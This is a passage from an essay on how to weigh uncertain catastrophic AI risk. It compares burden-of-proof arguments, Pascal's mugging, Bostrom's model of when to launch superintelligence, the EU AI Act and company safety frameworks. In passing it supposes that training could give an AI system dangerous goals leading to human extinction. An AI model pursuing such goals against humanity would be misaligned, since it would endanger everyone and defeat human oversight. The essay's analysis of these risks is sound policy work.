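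Another commenter asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and why a policy should have to help if the risk is negligible but not have to help if it is high. Both questions are fair. The claim about restrictions is an estimate of r, and it needs as much support as an estimate of p.

Allowing companies to go ahead is also a choice, and it affects people who haven't agreed to it. Reasonable people can reject both the claim that the risk is 10% and the claim that it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that governments don't normally demand proof of safety before letting people do something, and that if they did, anyone with a frightening story could stop anything. That is a good general rule, but governments make exceptions for activities that could kill people. A company has to provide evidence that a new drug or nuclear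 reactor is safe before selling or running it, even if it has never harmed anyone.

The test of helping even if the risk is negligible also excludes some worthwhile measures. The cheap measure is worth its cost at every estimate from 0.4% to 12%, but it fails the test because it only reduces the risk. A smoke alarm fails too, since it is useless in a house that will never catch fire. Better security at AI companies passes more easily, because it also protects them against ordinary thieves.

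*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to prepare without estimating likelihoods. It notes that Britain's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. Ranking dangers by likelihood and impact didn't work well for pandemics. Influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

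Mengesha and colleagues instead collect AI crises that are as different as possible and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. They then rank those abilities by several rules. One counts every ability that helps without backfiring, and another uses only the worst crises. In a pilot that covered 13 of 65 abilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. A government could begin with these before deciding which crisis is most likely. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and don't put much weight on the exact ranking. Under one rule, which counts only decisive abilities, containing AI systems already in use came first instead. Containing them may require the kind of power over companies that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify.

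### Big bang, low bar

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, whereas the philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts it on people who want to dismiss the danger. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that described talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Price takes no position on how large the risk is, but he argues that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty the stakes required.

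Price's main comparison is with the loss of *Challenger*. The day before the launch, engineer Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but overruled their engineers after a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Price thinks much weaker warnings should be enough for superintelligence, because it could put eight billion lives at risk rather than seven.

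Price uses commercial aviation to suggest an acceptable level of risk. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even at that level, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 800. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher than this limit.

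The *Challenger* comparison has two weaknesses. Boisjoly and his colleagues were the obvious experts on the seals, while leading AI researchers disagree about the risk from AI, as Price acknowledges. And we lose little by postponing a launch until a warmer day, but postponing superintelligence for decades could mean giving up a great deal. Aviation's safety record is also a hard standard for a new technology to meet, since airlines reached it only after decades of crashes.

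Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions take into account that some mistakes are worse than others. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients so that they miss very few real ones. Criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict very few innocent ones. These examples suggest that Price can be right about some decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor about others. A patient with chest pain gets a blood test on slight suspicion, but no surgeon would open his chest on the same evidence. Similarly, a small chance of catastrophe justifies safety research and inspections of AI companies, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence needs a much stronger case.

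### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

If a bigger possible disaster always lowers the probability needed to justify acting, a big enough one seems to justify acting on any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they would give up by believing. In a similar problem called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. However little you believe him, he can always promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

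Some arguments about extinction work like this because they count everyone who might ever live. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls a claim that Bostrom made in 2013. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so the claim assumes that at least 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake:

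10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

Someone who accepts this argument will put almost any reduction in existential risk ahead of every other cause. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such reasoning literally.

Price replies that this worry doesn't currently apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. If the risk of extinction is 3%, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 240 million, and the cheap measure would reduce it by 24 million. This calculation doesn't involve future generations or infinite stakes. People insure their houses against fires whose probability is much lower than 3%.

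Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They say that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would imply drastic policies, so they insist on a method behind the 1%. Their objection is that nobody knows whether the probability is tiny, and the mugger's offer indeed gets no better if he claims a 3% chance of keeping his promise. But the cases differ, because the mugger can promise a larger reward whenever his victim hesitates, and larger promises deserve less belief. The chance that training gives a system dangerous goals doesn't depend on how many lives anyone says are at stake.

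The worry applies more strongly to small contributions to safety, because their value depends on how much they change the risk. Suppose a $1 million grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that saves eight lives in expectation, at $125,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of rich countries. But nobody can tell whether the grant lowers the risk by one in a billion, lowers it by one in a trillion or raises it, and knowing that the total risk is 3% wouldn't help.

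### Bostrom's operation

A decision about superintelligence also depends on what people would gain from it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery, and asks when people should launch it if only the interests of those alive today count.

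In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they will die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching it now, as opposed to never, increases life expectancy if the risk x satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97.1% is low enough. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33.3%.

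People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose their work removes 10% of the remaining risk P each year. A year's delay then raises the chance of a successful launch by 0.1 × P, but about one person in forty dies while waiting and misses the benefits. The gain and the loss balance when

0.1 × P = 0.025 × (1 − P)

which gives P = 20%. (The exact calculation gives about 19%.) If the risk starts higher, people should wait until it falls to about that level. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that the best time to launch is when the risk is still about 69%.

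The next table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Discounting at 3% means each year of life counts about 3% less than the year before.

| Risk now, and how fast it falls | Best delay without discounting | With 3% discounting | With 3% discounting, if life afterwards is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | none | 29 years | none |
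| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |
| 80%, falling 50% a year | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |

If the risk is 50% and falls slowly, discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years, and assuming a better life afterwards brings it back to zero. These assumptions matter much less if safety research is fast.

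Bostrom also argues that if safety research speeds up once researchers can study the system directly, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse, for instance by pushing development into military laboratories. A pause can increase the danger even without counting the cures lost to delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that an extra month of research makes later development safer but adds exposure to risk while the developer is learning.

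The most important assumption is that only the welfare of people alive today counts. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that this ethical framework decides the answer in advance. Others objected that existing people want the world to continue after them, and that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as inescapable servitude. Häggström adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

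Bostrom replied in the discussion that he doesn't endorse this framework all things considered, but that it is worth working out what one part of a more complex moral view implies. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but his simple model treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of half of humanity, even though the survivors could rebuild.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that humanity's future is worth an extra F years of life for each person alive today. Assume that this future is safe if nobody builds a superintelligence, and that a successful one wouldn't make it any better. Launching now is then better than never launching if

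(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F, or x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

Setting F at 14,000 years lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 8.8%, and setting it at 140,000 lowers it to just under 1%. These limits would be higher if a superintelligence also protected humanity from other dangers, as Bostrom expects. In this version, whether the risk is 0.4% or 12% changes the decision only for someone who sets F between about 10,000 and 340,000 years. Someone with a lower F would launch even at 12%, and someone with a higher F would not launch even at 0.4%.

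### Likelihood in laws and company rules

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that EU officials have not presented a specific method for calculating it. The definition also doesn't make clear which event the probability refers to. If a system has a one in a million chance of harming someone each time it runs, and people run it ten million times a day, it will harm about ten people a day, so the risk may seem low per run but high per day. The Act also covers harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, which is difficult to measure on the same scale as injuries.

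Legislators sorted AI systems largely by purpose. They banned some uses, such as recognising employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. They imposed duties on others they considered high-risk, such as helping judges interpret the law. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach to risk. They also note that companies can exempt some systems from the high-risk category if they judge that those systems pose no significant risk. They warn that companies may engage in "risk hacking" to get their systems into a lower category if they can choose their own method of measuring risk.

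AI developers mostly avoid probabilities in their safety rules. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), companies have since published frameworks that try to define the capability thresholds that would trigger a response, such as tighter security or a pause in deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and don't express how likely or severe the harm would be. This makes them easier to apply, because a company can test whether its model helps people make a weapon without estimating how likely anyone is to use the weapon. But Mengesha and colleagues note that developers set very different thresholds and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

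Many developers also consider only the danger their own model would add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, even though they created the danger together.

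Touzet and colleagues outline an approach closer to nuclear regulation. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the model, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance before allowing an AI system's release. They leave the choice of limit to policymakers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks. Touzet and colleagues also find that all five industries they studied combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for AI, because they don't understand in enough detail how their trained systems work.

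With a limit as strict as Price's one in 10 million, the regulator wouldn't have to choose between the median superforecaster and the median expert, because both put the risk far above it. But no feasible amount of testing could show that a superintelligence met the limit, so the rule would in effect ban superintelligence until someone found another way to prove it safe. With a limit of 1%, the same system could pass if the regulator relied on superforecasters and fail if it relied on experts.
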